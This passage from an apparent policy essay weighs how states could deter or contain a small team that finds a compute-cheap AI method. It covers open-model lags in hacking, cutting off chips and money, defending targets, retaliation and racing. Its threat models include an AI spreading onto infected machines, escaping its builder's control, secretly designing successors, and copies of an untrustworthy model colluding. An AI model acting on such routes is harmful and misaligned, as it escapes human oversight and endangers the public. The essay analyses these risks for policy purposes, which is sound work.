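Once a large power learned the new method, its advantage would depend on how much the method improves with more compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) distinguishes compute-dependent innovations, which help most in large training runs, from compute-independent ones, which help at any size. The Transformer is compute-dependent, since its advantage grows with scale, but a brain-like method could be either. If it produced about as good a system on a thousand chips as on a million, the larger power could run more copies of that system but might not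 be able to train a much smarter one.

### How long the leaders stay ahead

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give some idea of how long a lead lasts. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag may be longer for hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short security tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the network attack, it matched a model almost seven months older. Open models released between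 January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

It isn't clear whether the gap between open and closed models is still closing. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. AISI warns that its own result doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

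Developers using much less compute can sometimes catch up quickly. On Epoch AI's index, the open model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, released less than seven months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and Grok 5 × 10^26, about 86 times as much, though it calls the Grok figure speculative. If the compute needed to reach a given score fell sixfold each year, it should have taken two and a half years before a model could match Grok with as little compute as Kimi used. A thousand H100s could have trained Kimi in about five and a half months.

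All these lags are for LLMs whose developers could read much of the same research, use similar software and learn from one another's models. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why another open model, Kimi K3, still trails so far in hacking. Nobody could distil a secret system whose outputs they had never seen, or copy a method they didn't know existed. DeepSeek's quick response to o1 is also a weak guide to how soon others could match such a system, because R1 was still a language model and o1's abilities were public. Open models took longer to catch up with GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that it was more than a year before one matched it.

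The measured lags also show only how long smaller developers take to catch up with large ones, not how soon a large company would understand something that a small team had found first. AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders with the best closed models can prepare. If the hidden team were ahead, it would have that time instead, and the defenders would not know they were behind.

### Cutting off compute, networks and money

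A builder with a thousand chips who wants to run many more copies has to get more hardware, which is the step outsiders are most likely to notice. At the 2025 price, another 99,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost nearly $5 million a day, which many companies could afford for a week or two.

Pilz and colleagues propose that cloud companies check who their large customers are, watch for suspicious activity and develop ways to quickly shut down a model that is causing harm. The companies could question any new customer who wanted more than a few thousand chips, without having to know which of 10,000 small clusters was dangerous. Banks could likewise question large payments to chip dealers. Defenders of MAIM could reasonably adopt this approach, because it again ties the red line to something large and visible.

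To cut off a project that had already rented its chips, the authorities would have to know which accounts it used and close all of them before anyone copied the weights. A model the size of Covenant-72B, at 144 gigabytes, takes only about 19 minutes to send over an ordinary one-gigabit connection. After that, the builder could start again wherever it found chips. Pilz and colleagues mention that Amazon's cloud business dropped the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Parler was back online with another host about five weeks later, even though it was well known and easy to recognize.

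Cutting off network access and money also has little effect on a builder that already owns its chips and works offline, or one funded by its government. It would keep such a builder small, but that helps only if a small system can't do much harm.

A system might also overcome its initial hardware limits by finding ways to run or train more efficiently, so that the same thousand chips would do more work every month. Human researchers already make such improvements, though slowly. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, partly because of cheaper hardware. The table shows how long the small builder would need to match what 10 million chips could do with the original method. The two faster rates of improvement are invented.

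| Improvement in efficiency | Time for 1,000 chips to catch up |
|---|---|
| 13-fold a year | 3.6 years |
| doubling every month | 13 months |
| doubling every week | 3 months |

A shortage of chips for experiments might keep the faster rates from lasting, as Inference Magazine's argument implies. But a method that trains a system in hours would also let experiments run on little compute. Nobody can rule out a burst of rapid improvement on a small cluster, and the authorities would probably see no sign of it.

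The system could also spread to other people's machines. Suppose it infected 1.6 million, as many as Emotet did, and 1 per cent of them had good gaming chips, each with between a tenth and a third of an H100's computing power. Those chips would add 1,600 to 5,300 H100-equivalents, more than the project started with. Spreading this way would work best if each machine could run a complete copy, as Byrnes expects. A model that needed dozens of linked chips would be much harder to hide on stolen hardware.

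Tests of current models offer limited reassurance. AISI reports that GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading closed model for the first 11 of the 32 steps in its simulated network attack, then stalled. The network had no active defenders, so it was easier to attack than a well-protected real one. But a new system that could do the work of the best human hackers might do far better than GLM-5.2, and cutting off its original site would then achieve very little.

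### Protecting likely targets

Governments can protect hospitals, power grids and weapons laboratories without knowing who has the dangerous system or where it is, but they need to know what it would probably attack. This is deterrence by denial applied to the use of the system, and unlike sabotage, it doesn't harm the innocent owner of a thousand chips. But it is slow, so governments would have to do much of the work years before anyone knew a breakthrough had happened.

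Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers use their better models for defence, such as finding security holes before weaker models can exploit them. Even if the models were equally good, a defender with 10,000 times as many copies could check much more software. They also suggest controls on physical ingredients, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Even with a cheaply trained AI, somebody still has to make a pathogen, and the companies that sell DNA are easier to supervise than every cluster of chips.

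Attack may still be cheaper than defence. When developers fix a security hole in open-source software, they often publish the corrected code before users receive the update, which can show attackers where the hole is. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to build working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Mozilla could reduce the risk by sending out updates sooner, but many organisations would still install them late.

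Defenders can benefit from cheap models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because extortionists can change their tactics in a week, which is too fast for a hospital to match.

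Defence looks harder in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even an excellent protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. Barnett and Scher are also pessimistic about relying on defensive technology, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. Ten thousand times as many AI doctors would help to design a vaccine, but factories would still have to make it and people would have to take it. In such cases, Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to restrict who can develop the capability at all. That would again depend on controls on chips and research, which a small project is likely to evade.

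Extra copies of a defensive AI also don't help if nobody lets them act. An AI that protects a power grid may need access to the grid's control systems and permission to act without waiting for a person to approve each step. With that access, an AI that makes a mistake or has been tampered with could cause a blackout.

### Threatening retaliation for use

A state could tolerate the development of a dangerous system and threaten severe punishment for attacking anyone with it. It would no longer need inspections to detect a violation, because a collapsed power grid or an epidemic is easy to notice. It would still have to identify the attacker, which can be difficult, as with any threat of punishment. But it could spend months investigating if the attack had left it able to retaliate.

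A threat to punish attacks and coercion reduces what a builder can gain from a system. Suppose the system is worth 1,000 to its builder, 800 from attacking or coercing others and 200 from peaceful products. An even chance of suffering a harm of 2,000 is an expected loss of 1,000, which is more than the builder would gain by attacking. The system would then be worth 200, which the builder could keep by using it only peacefully. This gives the builder something to lose, and the threat is easier to believe than a threat to start a war over a training run. But the builder would still finish the system, since 200 is far more than a thousand chips cost, and might later decide to attack with it.

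The threat of retaliation works only against uses that somebody can recognise as an attack. CNAS lists five ways in which AGI could shift power between the United States and China: faster economic growth, influence over what people read and see, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects at home. Retaliation is an obvious answer only to military force. A country that used its AI to grow rich or to persuade foreign voters might gain a great deal of power without giving its rivals a clear reason to strike. The most dangerous use might be to have the system design its successor, which it could do out of rivals' sight.

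A government's threat to bomb the builder would not deter a system that has escaped the builder's control. The threat could still make the builder more careful beforehand, if the builder expected to be held responsible. Small groups that welcome destruction would be no easier to deter from using a system than from building one.

Retaliation also fails if the first use is decisive. If Fearon is right, nuclear powers would still be able to threaten retaliation for some time, but countries without nuclear weapons would need an ally to promise to retaliate for them.

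### Using the same method on more chips

A great power that learned the hidden team's method could use it on a larger scale. A training run of 10^24 FLOP that takes 1,000 H100s 29 days would take 100,000 of them about seven hours. The larger power could then run thousands of times as many copies to look for attacks and design countermeasures. If the small team had a four-month head start, an owner of 10 million chips could in principle do the same amount of work in less than 18 minutes.

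That comparison overstates the larger power's advantage. The larger power first has to learn that the method exists and then steal it, buy it or work it out. It also has to take chips from paying customers and write software for a kind of AI that its engineers have never seen. Meanwhile, the small team might do something irreversible. The option works best against a builder that is slow to act or whose plans need far more copies than it can run.

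It could also create the danger that MAIM was meant to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI isn't in any country's interest, because a country in a hurry takes less care. Racing makes it more likely to lose control of its AI, provoke a preventive war or let a few people seize power with it. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that rivals may not be racing and that a country can influence whether they do. They accept that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race.

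That exception is hard to apply here because the small team has already finished. A government that knew this could argue with some justification that it was too late for restraint. But the risk of losing control might be greater than in an ordinary race, since the government would be running an unfamiliar system on 10,000 times as much hardware after perhaps a few days of testing. Pilz and colleagues point out that a model too hard to control would be hard to use for defence, and that developers who stopped to make it safe would lose some of their lead.

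A more cautious government could run many copies of a model no more capable than the small team's and give them only defensive work, such as repairing software. It would give up the chance of a decisive advantage but avoid some of the risk of training a stronger model. This seems much safer than an all-out race, though thousands of copies of an untrustworthy model could still do enormous damage if they acted together.

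Other great powers would have to decide whether to believe the government. It would be running the new method in huge data centres that its rivals can find and attack, so MAIM's threat would work again, this time against the defender. Hendrycks and Khoja could fairly say that this would restrain a state from using somebody else's discovery to seek dominance. But a rival could not easily tell from outside whether the state was seeking dominance or protecting its power grid, and if the rival bombed the data centres, the small team would face much less opposition.
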